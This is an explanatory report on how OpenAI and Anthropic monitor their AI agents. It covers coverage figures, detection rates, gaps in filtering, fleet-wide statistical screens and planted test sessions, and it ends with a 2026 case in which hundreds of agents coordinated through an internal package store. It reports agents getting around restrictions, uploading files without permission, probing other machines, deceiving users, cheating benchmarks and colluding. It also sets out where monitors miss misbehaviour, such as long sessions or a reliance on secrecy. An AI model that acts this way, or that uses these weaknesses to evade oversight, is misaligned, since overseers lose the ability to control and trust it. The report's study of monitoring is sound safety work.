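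Monitors can often detect misbehaviour from an agent's actions, even without written reasoning. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on SHADE-Arena, a set of exercises in which an agent attempts a harmful side task during ordinary work. The monitor flagged 97% of attempts by agents that reasoned in writing and 94% of attempts by agents that did not. Another monitor, which reads only the model's own output, did just as well on stealthy examples after researchers removed direct mentions of the side goal from the reasoning. It did worse, at 72%, on isolated passages of synthetic reasoning. In some of the passages it missed, the model considered a harmful action and then decided against it. Anthropic would still like to catch such cases when the signs are clear.

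### OpenAI's internal agents

In March 2026 OpenAI reported that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for signs of misalignment. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then OpenAI's most powerful model. It read the whole conversation, including everything the agent had seen, every tool call, and the chain of thought. People reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes. The remaining 0.1% of traffic came mainly from unusual or local set-ups that OpenAI was still working to connect.

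The monitor found agents that disguised commands, called other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, and tried to upload files to the public internet. Some agents also wrote text designed to manipulate their users. In one case, after hundreds of identical requests for the time, an agent began answering with instructions that would have made the "user" delete files. OpenAI put this down to extreme confusion. It had found no real case of a model committing sabotage, pursuing hidden goals, or deliberately underperforming.

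The monitor caught everything that employees had reported on their own, as well as cases they hadn't reported. That is a fairly easy test, since it can't reveal misbehaviour that both the employees and the monitor missed. The monitor's coverage is more impressive. If agents inside OpenAI misbehaved as a group, the monitor would have read nearly all of their transcripts, whereas a small sample might include only one or two.

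OpenAI's July post describes a model built to work by itself for very long periods. During limited internal use, it behaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had not anticipated. One agent was told to post its results only on the company's internal chat system, but the public project it was working on asked participants to submit results to the project itself. The agent spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and then published the work. Earlier models had given up at the same point.

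OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions for signs that the agent is getting around a user's limits or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. To test it, OpenAI reran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved before. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. In one missed case, an agent explored its user's other machines and tried but failed to enter colleagues' machines.

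OpenAI gives no detection rate for this test, and the model did not always repeat its earlier misbehaviour in the reruns. The company had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. The alert goes to the user of the paused session, and the post describes no comparison of pauses between users. So if several users' agents shared a fault, each user could take it for a local one, like the forty banks in the earlier example.

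### Anthropic's offline monitoring

Anthropic's main system works offline, reading transcripts after the agent has acted. It therefore can't prevent misbehaviour, but it can produce evidence while there is still time to undo the damage or fix the model. The system grew quickly in early 2026. The table compares the version in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) with the one in the April update.

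| | February 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring model | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Main coverage | At least 10% of code edits and commands, for over 90% of employees | All outputs with written reasoning from the most common agent software, for most internal users |
| First-stage flags | About 10,000 a week | About 1% of monitored traffic |
| Transcripts read by a researcher | About 20 a week | About 50 a week |

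The April system has two monitors. The output-only monitor reads what the model writes, including its reasoning. The full-exchange monitor also reads the prompts, which contain the user's instructions and the results of tool calls. It examines a quarter of the exchanges that contain actions from the most common agent software, plus everything the output-only monitor flags.

Sampling a quarter of the exchanges covers more than a quarter of the work. If the samples are independent, the monitor has a 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%, chance of examining at least one step of a ten-step run. A sample from late in the run may also contain most of the earlier steps. The chance is much lower for less common software, where the full-exchange monitor examines only 0.2% of traffic with signs of tool use. There, it has about a 10% chance of examining any step of a fifty-step run, although the output-only monitor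 may still read some of the run.

Anthropic first used a full-exchange monitor that decided immediately, then switched to one that reasons first. On synthetic transcripts of dangerous behaviour, detection rose from 92% to 100%. The share of internal traffic flagged also rose, from 0.3% early in Mythos Preview's internal use to 1% later. Flags aren't confirmed misbehaviour, and because the monitor changed in the meantime, the increase can't show whether the model was behaving worse.

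The reasoning monitor caught fewer attacks in longer sessions. On a hard set of test transcripts, it caught 87% of attacks. This fell to 63% with 200,000 tokens of harmless work added before the attack, and to 32% with another 200,000 added after it. Anthropic considers the last test less like its real set-up, in which the monitor runs many times during a session.

A METR employee also spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system and found several new ones, some of which Anthropic has fixed. None was as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. Anthropic concedes that certain strategies could make detection very unlikely if a model knew of them, and that its defences depend to a significant extent on secrecy. It asked Mythos Preview and earlier models to guess the system's most important weaknesses, and they did not name the known ones. Their failure to guess is reassuring about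 a model acting alone, but it would offer less protection if one agent found a weakness and left a note about it for others.

### Flags that never reached a person

In both versions, filters and summaries leave few enough flags for researchers to read. In April the second stage removed 95% of the full-exchange monitor's flags. To test the filter, Anthropic added five transcripts to a day's traffic, taken from an exercise in which people had imitated a misbehaving model. The filter removed one of the five, but five transcripts are too few to give a reliable rate.

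Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of jobs on Anthropic's computing clusters, apparently by accident. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the second-stage filter did not pass them on. Anthropic attributes this mainly to the filter's emphasis on the most dangerous kinds of sabotage, and says it would have wanted to see such clear violations of users' intentions.

The system also found several of the most serious things Mythos Preview did during internal use, as well as cases of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise detected. In a separate exercise, researchers deliberately trained a model to misbehave only in certain circumstances. Anthropic's alignment assessment, the set of tests it runs on a new model, did not reveal the problem, but the monitoring system flagged the model's harmful behaviour. Monitoring real use can therefore catch misbehaviour that testing misses, provided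 that it covers the places where the model misbehaves.

### Training and evaluations

The April system did not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Separate monitors cover that stage, and one episode there resembles the problem of many agents going wrong together. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had apparently learned to do this on tasks that did mention one. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from an earlier version of the model.

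This was correlated behaviour, and Anthropic found it and corrected the model. Conditions were unusually good, though, because Anthropic owned every task, kept every transcript and knew the model's instructions. Even so, some human reviewers dismissed the monitors' correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, which left those tasks in use for longer.

Training can also damage the evidence that monitors need. If a model is scored on how its reasoning reads, it can score higher by writing innocent-looking reasoning without changing its behaviour. Anthropic tries to avoid this, but found that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of its runs. It traced this to several misconfigurations and added technical safeguards. When it later built a classifier to catch escape attempts during training, it modified the design so that training would not teach the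 model to evade it. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, is harder to monitor.

The largest monitoring gap that Anthropic admitted in August was in evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it had only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. Tests run by outside organisations had the weakest coverage. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out that the company's earliest evaluation incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office argued that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

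Anthropic has since built a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also ran automated monitors over recent internal evaluations. They found no case of a model breaking through the boundary of its sandbox (an isolated computing environment). They did find faulty settings that models had used, but none of these led to outside systems being compromised.

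Anthropic extended its offline monitoring that summer, but acknowledged in its August risk report that the monitoring still missed some employees and some activity on sensitive clusters (quoted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*). In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

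### How much of this reaches customers

Both companies' coverage figures are for internal traffic. Neither OpenAI's July post nor Anthropic's February and April reports give a comparable figure for customers' agents.

| Where the agent runs | Monitoring of the model's own behaviour |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal coding agents | Whole conversations, for 99.9% of traffic in March 2026 |
| OpenAI's long-running model, in limited internal use | Whole sequence of actions, with power to pause the session |
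| Anthropic's internal agents | Most agent use, partly by sampling |
| Outside cyber tests of Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards | Anthropic asks the tester to monitor reasoning, actions and network activity during the run |
| Anthropic's apps, direct API and cloud platforms | Reports from users; no coverage figure for automated monitoring of this kind |
| OpenAI's apps and API | Not covered in the July post, which describes internal use |
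| Claude Gov | No monitoring of usage as of February 2026 |

Anthropic says its employees often learn of strange behaviour from ordinary customers through emails, social media posts and the thumbs-down button in its apps. All three depend on a customer noticing the behaviour and deciding to report it. The practices Anthropic asks outside testers to follow do not apply to customers who use models with the usual safeguards in place.

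Claude Gov is a version of Claude for national security work, with fewer refusals. It runs on Amazon's cloud for classified material, and its users must hold security clearances. Anthropic wrote of this channel in February, "we do not currently monitor usage". Some customers also use fine-tuned models, which Anthropic or the customer has trained further for a particular job. Anthropic had not assessed the alignment of these models, although it describes their use as generally small in scale. Further training can change how a model behaves, so a fine-tuned model could have a fault that is absent from the versions Anthropic has checked.

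METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study in which Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic took part. METR examined the capabilities, alignment and monitoring of the companies' most advanced models. In its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, METR concluded that the companies' internal agents may have been both able and inclined to begin a small "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without any person knowing. The study covered agents that the companies use themselves, so it doesn't settle how Google or Meta would notice a fault in customers' agents.

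Extending internal monitoring to customers would be difficult even with full transcripts. When an agent at Anthropic deletes a job, the company can look up its owner and ask the employee what they wanted. But when the insurer's agent deletes a file, Anthropic knows only the permissions that appear in the prompt. The insurer may have given broader permission in a contract or a meeting, or may have forbidden the action in a policy that the agent never received.

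Privacy is an obstacle to monitoring inside Anthropic too. As of February, a fairly small minority of its employees had opted out, some because they worked with user data that needed protections the monitor couldn't yet provide. Many customers work mostly with data of that kind.

### Reading one session at a time

A monitor that compares an agent's report with its actions improves on misuse monitoring, because it could detect that each of the four hundred agents that disabled a safety test had misled its user.

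But the monitor would judge each of the four hundred sessions separately. If Anthropic's second stage treated these cases like the mass deletions, it would drop them because none looks like serious sabotage. Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation on the flags that remain, and a summary covering many sessions could in principle show that hundreds of agents had taken the same shortcut. But Anthropic describes the tool as picking out the most concerning actions, which may not be the most common.

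Coordinated agents leave clearer traces in each session because an agent has to read or write a message. In the earlier example of thirty agents with a shared folder, a monitor that reads the transcript of the agent that supplied the password will see the note, the reply and perhaps the agent's reasons for answering. It could flag that agent without knowing that 29 others use the folder, but it would probably describe the problem as one agent leaking a password.

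In one harmless case, another company's model used such a trace left by the long-running OpenAI model. OpenAI quickly withdrew the result its agent had published without permission, but other participants had already seen it. Prime Intellect, an AI company, was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on the same public challenge. Claude found the OpenAI agent's work, built on it and credited it, as OpenAI describes in a footnote. Monitoring the first session would have shown an unauthorised upload, and monitoring the second would have shown an agent reading a public page, but only someone who looked at the public project could connect the two.

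### Many chances to catch the same fault

A large fleet also gives a monitor many chances to catch a fault, and Anthropic relies on this. Suppose a model meets *n* good opportunities for sabotage and takes each one independently with probability *p*. The value of *p* most likely to produce exactly one attempt is 1/*n*. Even then, the chance of exactly one attempt is

(1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹

The chance of exactly one attempt is 44% for three opportunities and falls towards 37% as the number of opportunities grows. The model is therefore more likely to make either no attempts or at least two than to make exactly one. If a monitor catches 80% of attempts and its misses are independent, it has a 96% chance of catching at least one of two attempts.

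Monitoring looks even more likely to catch correlated behaviour. If a monitor had only a 1% chance of flagging each of the four hundred disabled tests to a person, and those chances were independent, there would be about a 98% chance that somebody saw at least one. One case may be enough to start a search for the others.

Both calculations assume independence. Anthropic makes an exception for a first attack that changes the model's weights or prompts in a way that discourages later ones. Messages between agents could have a similar effect, since agents told that a job is done would have no reason to try it. The monitor's misses may not be independent either. If it classifies disabling a failing test as a sensible shortcut, it will probably miss all four hundred cases.

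thezvi raises another doubt about the version of this argument in Anthropic's August report. A dangerous kind of misalignment may not look distinct from the milder kinds that the company already detects and tolerates. In that case even several flags might not alarm anyone.

### When the monitor shares the agent's faults

The monitor is a language model, usually from the same company as the agent. GPT-5.4 Thinking monitored OpenAI's coding agents, and Claude Opus 4.6 monitored Claude Mythos Preview. A monitor might collude with a related model by deliberately overlooking its misbehaviour. It might also miss misbehaviour without colluding, because both models learned the same bad habit. In the experiments on pairs of agents described earlier, two agents on the same model usually failed on the same missions. A monitor could share failures with an agent in the same way.

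To look for collusion, Anthropic researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts that Claude models had scored, in settings such as training. They chose a substantial minority of these by methods that did not depend on the scores, including random sampling, and found few important misses and no signs of deliberate tampering. They also ran small tests in which a misaligned monitor might have reason to overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself, and saw nothing concerning. But a model wrote the test scenarios, which Anthropic says were probably not very realistic, and Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the grading.

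A provider can also use several different monitors. OpenAI's monitoring researchers say they check each run more than once and use older models as some of the monitors. A weaker monitor may have different blind spots, but it may also miss more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February describes an experiment in which agents pursued a second task alongside their assigned one while another model tried to detect this. Detection depended on how strong the monitor was relative to the agent. An older model from the same company may also have learned from much of the same training material, so a model from another company would probably be more independent, though the experiments on pairs of agents suggest it would not be completely independent.

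People reading randomly chosen transcripts provide a check that doesn't depend on any model's judgement. They can find a habit that every monitor classifies as normal, but only if it is common enough to appear in the sample. Someone who reads fifty transcripts a week has about a 40% chance each week of seeing a habit that appears in one session out of a hundred. If the habit appears in one session out of ten thousand, finding the first case would take about four years on average.

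## Detecting a change in behaviour across a whole fleet

A provider can count far more sessions than its staff can read. Someone who reads fifty random transcripts a week may take years to find a rare behaviour, but if a classifier scores every session, the provider can total the flags each day and check for unusual totals. It needs to keep only the classifier's results, not the text, so the count can include customers with zero data retention.

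A count can also reveal problems spread too thinly for any one customer to see. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that when agents from many organisations meet on public infrastructure, failures can appear at the scale of the whole population, beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls.

### A measure, a baseline and a test

To detect an anomaly in a population, a provider first chooses something to count, such as flagged sessions or visits to a web address. It then sets a baseline, which is the count it expects on a normal day and how much that count usually varies. Finally, it tests whether today's count is further above the expected count than chance would explain.

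Detection depends heavily on which measure the provider tracks. Suppose agents across the fleet disable tests in 20,000 sessions a day, nearly always because a developer asked them to. Chance alone moves that number by about 141 (the square root of 20,000). The four hundred agents that each disable a safety test would add 400 sessions, or 2.8 times that much. A jump that large happens by chance about once in 14 months on a single measure, so a provider that tracked a thousand such measures would see two or three every day.

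Now suppose the provider counts only sessions in which an agent disabled a test without being asked and then reported success. If that normally happens 100 times a day, the daily count varies by about 10 by chance, so 400 more cases would be unmistakable. But the provider can count these sessions only if it has a monitor that compares actions with requests and somebody has thought to look for this behaviour.

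### Why baselines move

Each new model behaves differently. For example, Anthropic noticed that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote longer answers than its predecessor. Anthropic then added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to keep answers short, which changed the agents' behaviour again. A large new customer can also change the number of flags if the classifier flags its kind of work more often.

Existing customers also change what they do. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and estimated that the value of the typical task rose by about 25%. Improving the monitor can also change the flag rate, as when Anthropic's internal rate rose after the company switched to a monitor that reasons before it decides.

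A provider can keep its baseline current by using only the last few weeks of data, but a fault that grows slowly then becomes part of the baseline before it triggers an alarm.

A disposition that a model has had since its release causes no change in its behaviour after that date. Suppose that, from its first day, a new model disables a test without permission in one session out of 25,000. At ten million sessions a day, that is 400 cases every day, so no day looks unusual. The count jumps only on release day, when many other counts jump too. If the previous model had the same habit, the count doesn't jump on release day either.

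### Ten million sessions a day

Suppose a fleet runs 10 million sessions a day, and its classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The provider should expect about 10,000 false flags a day. If sessions are independent, the standard deviation, which measures the usual random spread, is

√(10,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 100

An alarm set at three standard deviations above the baseline, or 10,300 flags, would go off by chance about once every two years.

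If one session in 100,000 misbehaves and the classifier catches 80% of such sessions, the fault adds 80 flags a day. This is less than one standard deviation of the daily count, so the alarm would go off on only about 1.4% of days. If one session in 10,000 misbehaves, the fault adds 800 flags a day, which is eight standard deviations, and the alarm would go off on the first day.

This only works if the baseline is steady. If it typically drifts by 5% a day, the drift alone moves the count by 500 flags. Together, drift and chance give a spread of about 510 flags. An extra 800 flags is then only 1.6 times the spread, and a rise that large would happen about one day in 17 with no fault.

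If the baseline is steady, the smaller fault would eventually stand out. Over 30 days, it adds 2,400 flags, while the random spread grows only to about 550. But by then, a provider with a 30-day retention rule would be about to delete the earliest transcripts. If the baseline drifts, waiting may not help, because the drift can also build up from day to day.

The assumption that sessions are independent is also generous, because one customer's software may run the same job many times and set off the classifier each time. If the 10,000 false flags came from 400 customers with 25 flags each, the random spread would be about 20 customers, or 500 flags, which is as large as the 5% drift.

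Scoring each action separately makes the problem worse. SyFI's *TraceLab*, a public collection of coding-agent records from 52 users, contains 743,819 tool calls in 8,058 sessions, or about 92 per session. At that rate, a 0.1% false-positive rate per call would produce about 920,000 false flags a day across 10 million daily sessions. Even if the calls were independent, the daily count would have a standard deviation of about 960, enough to hide the larger fault if each misbehaving session adds only one flag.

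### What the sessions have in common

The 80 extra flags are hard to see because they look like the other 10,000. But if all 80 sessions contacted the same web address, which agents normally contact in only about two sessions a day, the provider could spot the increase by counting visits to that address.

The provider wouldn't know in advance which address to watch, so it would have to watch them all. Watching more addresses produces more coincidences, but the number would still stand out. If the provider watched a million addresses that each averaged two sessions a day, and set the alarm at 15 sessions in a day, chance would trigger an alarm about once every eight months. The count would work even if the classifier had flagged none of the sessions, as long as the address appeared in the tool calls.

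Real traffic is less orderly than this. A new software package can send hundreds of unrelated agents to a new address in one morning. Somebody therefore still has to check what the address is, but that is far easier than sorting through 10,080 flags.

Coordinated agents are more likely to share a feature like this, because they need a place to communicate, such as the software store that OpenAI's agents used as a message board. Correlated behaviour sometimes has such a feature too. When Claude Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" during training, it was possible to count how often that phrase appeared. The four hundred agents that disable safety tests may have no such phrase or address in common.

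### Comparing groups with Hodoscope

A provider can also compare groups of sessions with each other instead of comparing today with yesterday. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool, published in April, that finds actions that are more common in one group of agent runs than in others. The tool does not need a description of misbehaviour in advance, because a person decides whether the actions it finds are a problem.

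An experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 shows why this could help. Researchers showed the model an action in which an agent looked up the answer to a coding test in the project's history. The model called the action "a routine investigation step". When the researchers described the trick and asked again, the model recognised the problem at once.

Hodoscope splits each run into tool calls. A language model describes each call in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for the likely reason. The description leaves out file and project names, so agents that do the same thing in different projects get nearly the same description. Another model turns the descriptions into embeddings, and a standard method called t-SNE places them on a two-dimensional map with similar actions close together.

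The tool then estimates how densely each group's actions cover each part of the map. For a group *g* and a point *p*, it calculates

Δ(p) = f(p) − (average density of the other groups at p)

where *f* is the density of group *g*. If the result is positive, the group performs that kind of action more than the others do, and the map shows the area in red. A reviewer clicks on points in the red areas to read the original actions. The tool can also suggest a reading order, which favours distinctive actions but spreads them over the map so that the reviewer doesn't keep reading the same thing.

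Zhong and colleagues tried it on three coding benchmarks with more than 63,000 actions in all. In Commit0, agents have to rewrite code that the benchmark's makers removed from a project, but they had left the original code where an agent could find it. Nobody had reported this flaw before. The model MiniMax-M2.5 exploited it heavily, and its score fell from 50% to 18.8% after the makers fixed the benchmark. Four other models each lost about 12 points.

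The other two tests found problems that were already known. ImpossibleBench sets tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, and the researchers compared GPT-5's actions on these with its actions on the ordinary versions. They also compared iQuest-Coder-V1 with four other models on the benchmark SWE-bench. The table shows how many actions a reviewer would read, on average, before reaching the first clear case.

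| Test | Clear cases as a share of the group's actions | Actions read with Hodoscope | Actions read in random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3.3% | 3 | 29 |

These cases were far more common than the faults in the fleet example. If agents misbehave once in every 10,000 sessions and each session has 92 tool calls, one call in 920,000 is bad. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour found in very few runs may not form a visible cluster.

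Cost is another obstacle. One test of 11,855 actions cost about $35. At that price, covering 920 million actions would cost about $2.7 million every day. Older, weaker models did the summarising and embedding about as well, and using them would reduce the cost, but a provider would probably still check only a sample, and so find even fewer examples of a rare fault.

The method also depends on which groups are compared, because the difference between them largely disappears if a misbehaviour is equally common in all of them. A provider would therefore learn little about the four hundred disabled safety tests by comparing one customer's agents with another's. Comparing the new model with an older one on the same tasks would work better, if the older model didn't have the habit. Using the same tasks also removes the problem of customers changing their work, so this comparison is probably the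 best way to look for a disposition that a model has had since its release.

Once a reviewer has found a behaviour, a provider can instruct its ordinary monitors to look for it, but this doesn't always improve detection. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to the instructions of several monitors. At a 5% false-positive rate, GPT-4.1's detection rose from 36.3% to 43.7%, but GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 86% to 58%. The researchers suggest that the examples may have made the stronger model focus on particular tricks.

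### What market regulators look for

Competition authorities have a similar problem with companies that secretly fix prices, since each bid may look normal on its own. In a January 2026 review, *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid describe the statistical screens these authorities use and consider how to apply them to AI agents.

Electricity regulators look for lasting changes in how companies bid (structural breaks) and for prices that are closer together than competition would normally produce (price compression). In public purchasing, investigators look for signs that bidders take turns to win. Some newer screens examine subgroups of bidders, so they can detect collusion even when only some of the companies in a market take part. A suspicious result usually leads to an audit and isn't treated as proof.

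The date of a structural break could help a provider find its cause. If agents started disabling tests unasked much more often on the day of a model release, the provider would suspect the model. If the increase appeared first at one company and then at others over several days, with no release to explain it, the provider might suspect that the behaviour was spreading from agent to agent.

Compression, where bids are unusually similar, is a weaker clue because agents that share a model tend to act alike even without coordinating. Similar bids from competing companies are suspicious because those companies have reasons to bid differently. Idowu and colleagues warn that shared training data and similar designs can produce behaviour that looks like coordination, and that for new uses of AI, nobody may know what normal independent behaviour looks like.

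One of the suggested audits could distinguish coordination from correlated behaviour. An auditor replays an episode with the agents' communication disturbed or partly removed. If the agents still act alike, they probably don't need to communicate to do it, which points to correlated behaviour. If the pattern disappears, they were probably coordinating. A provider could do this with its own agents, but for a customer's agents it would need the customer's files and tools.

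Idowu and colleagues also recommend random audits, because agents may learn to behave well when they expect scrutiny. However, their paper is a review, and they did not measure how well any of these screens would work on a provider's traffic.

### Four changes that reached users

The companies' own accounts of past faults show how fleet-wide changes are discovered. Each fault affected many users through the same model or the software around it, though none involved agents attacking anything.

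| Change | Began | Recognised | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-agreeable GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | By 27 April | Rollback began on 28 April |
| Three faults in serving Claude | 5 August 2025 (first fault) | Investigation opened in late August | 2 to 18 September |
| Goblins in ChatGPT's answers | November 2025 or earlier | Measured in November; cause traced after GPT-5.4's release | Personality setting retired in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 was also affected |
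| Three changes to Claude Code | 4 March 2026 (first change) | Reports under investigation from early March | 7 to 20 April |

An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that tests before launch generally looked good and that users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy (excessive agreeableness) and released the update.

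The trial may have been misleading because it used measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also added as a reward in training. A model that had learned to please people would score well on them. OpenAI now thinks the extra reward helped cause the problem.

OpenAI took about three days from the start of the release to recognise the change in behaviour, and user feedback was among the signals it was watching. Conditions favoured detection because the change was noticeable in ordinary conversation and reached a huge audience at once. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

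Anthropic took weeks to recognise the Claude faults. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that at first sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for longer texts, which gave worse answers. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation. On 29 August, a routine change in how it shared work among servers increased the share of misdirected requests, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

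Two more faults had appeared by then. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes removed the most likely next word from the model's choices. The symptoms looked random and pointed to no single cause. The routing error also tended to send the same users to the wrong servers repeatedly, so some users got many bad answers while others got none.

Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. The company wrote in a public notice that the routing error had affected "a small percentage" of requests for almost a month (quoted on 9 September in Willison, *Anthropic status*, 2025). Anthropic had identified the causes by 12 September, according to its log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025).

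The fault affected 0.8% of requests, making it 80 times as common as the fault in the worked example, which stood out clearly at one session in 10,000. It was common enough to detect, but Anthropic lacked a measure that responded to it. Comparing groups of servers might have helped, because the same model was running on other servers without the fault. On Amazon's cloud, the error never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

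OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a closer match for correlated behaviour that originates with the model. OpenAI's models had developed a habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1's launch, users complained that ChatGPT was too familiar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of creatures asked for "goblin" and "gremlin" to be included in the check, which found that their use had risen by 175% and 52% respectively.

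That rise was too large to be chance, but OpenAI didn't find it especially alarming at the time. When GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more often, the company looked again and divided the traffic by personality setting. A setting called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate in the rest of the traffic.

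This led OpenAI to a training reward that was meant to encourage the playful personality setting but had also favoured creature words. The habit had then spread to answers without that setting. Retiring the setting reduced mentions of goblins, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and mentioned them even more often than GPT-5.4 did without the setting.

OpenAI therefore detected a habit that its model had learned by itself and repeated to unrelated users. But a rare word is easy to count, and someone already had a hunch about which word to look for. Even then, OpenAI took about four months after the first measurement to retire the setting. If the model had learned to disable safety tests instead, OpenAI would have needed a similar hunch about a behaviour that has no obvious keyword.

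The Claude Code case shows that Anthropic still had difficulty with overlapping changes in 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company had reduced the agent's default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that made it forget its earlier reasoning, and added the instruction to write less. Each change affected different users at a different time, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first, neither Anthropic's tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems.

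The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic removed it after a broader set of tests included one that showed a 3% drop in performance. The bug remained for just over two weeks, although Anthropic believes it also made users reach their usage limits faster. This suggests the bug was visible in billing and usage data as well as in the text.

One customer found a clearer signal in its own logs. Claw Times, relaying a report in The Register, describes an analysis by Stella Laurenzo, who directs AMD's AI group. In 6,852 sessions, the average number of times the agent read code before editing it fell from 6.6 to 2. Laurenzo described her team's work as very consistent, which would have given her a steadier baseline than the whole fleet. The figures are secondhand and come from one customer, and they can't be used to separate the model's behaviour from changes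 in the software around it. But they suggest that a provider could learn a lot from a few customers with steady work who agreed to share simple counts.

### Planting known sessions

These four changes became public because somebody noticed them, so they can't show how many similar changes went unnoticed. A provider could measure its chance of detection by planting test sessions with known misbehaviour in live traffic.

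Staff would prepare the test sessions and send them through accounts that look like ordinary customers' accounts. The people who review alerts wouldn't know which sessions were tests. A few other staff would have a list of the tests, so they could stop a reviewer from banning an account or warning a customer over one. The agents' tools would connect only to dummy systems, so no test could cause real damage.

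If the provider plants *n* sessions and reviewers correctly identify *k* of them, the estimated chance of detection is *k/n*. For example, if they identify 120 out of 200, the estimate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The estimate is only precise if *n* is reasonably large. When Anthropic tested its internal filter this way, four of five transcripts got through, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to more than 99%.

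Staff could also record where each planted session was lost. Suppose the system recorded 190 of the 200, the classifier flagged 170, and reviewers opened 130 and correctly identified 120. The largest loss is the 40 flagged sessions that reviewers never opened, so more reviewers or a better filter would help more than a better classifier. The provider could run the same test under different retention settings to measure how much zero data retention reduces detection.

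To test whether anyone would notice a fault across the fleet, the provider has to plant groups of sessions that share the same fault. It could spread four hundred sessions with the same disabled test over four hundred test accounts, then see whether anyone connected them and suspected the model. Each group counts as one trial, however many sessions it contains. With 20 groups, an estimated detection rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. The provider could also vary the size of the groups to find out how common a fault must be before anyone notices, and how many days it takes.

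The main weakness is that staff can plant only misbehaviour they have thought of. Invented examples may also be more obvious than real ones, and a monitoring model might identify them as artificial. Recordings of real faults are better material. During its Claude Code investigation, Anthropic gave the faulty code changes to its automated code reviewer. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it was also given the related code, while Opus 4.6 did not.

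A provider could test its daily counts in the same way by adding a past fault, at its original rate, to old traffic data. An alarm on the second day would be some evidence that the provider would notice a similar fault. If there were no alarm for a month, the provider would need a different measure.

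## Agent groups that acted on their own in 2026, and who noticed

A provider that already has a real group of misbehaving agents to study doesn't have to plant one. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had given the agents a test and meant each to work alone. No person told them to cooperate or to attack anyone outside the test. OpenAI has since published an account of the warning signs its staff saw in the two months before the break-in, including how people interpreted each one.

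### How the agents found each other

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. An agent passes by breaking into a program and retrieving a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that block hacking in its products, to measure everything the models could do. Each agent had its own sandbox without direct internet access. The agents installed software through Artifactory, the internal store that they turned into a message board.

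Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat and, while searching the store, noticed traces of other agents. On the evening of 8 July, one agent left a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, according to METR, whose staff investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research.

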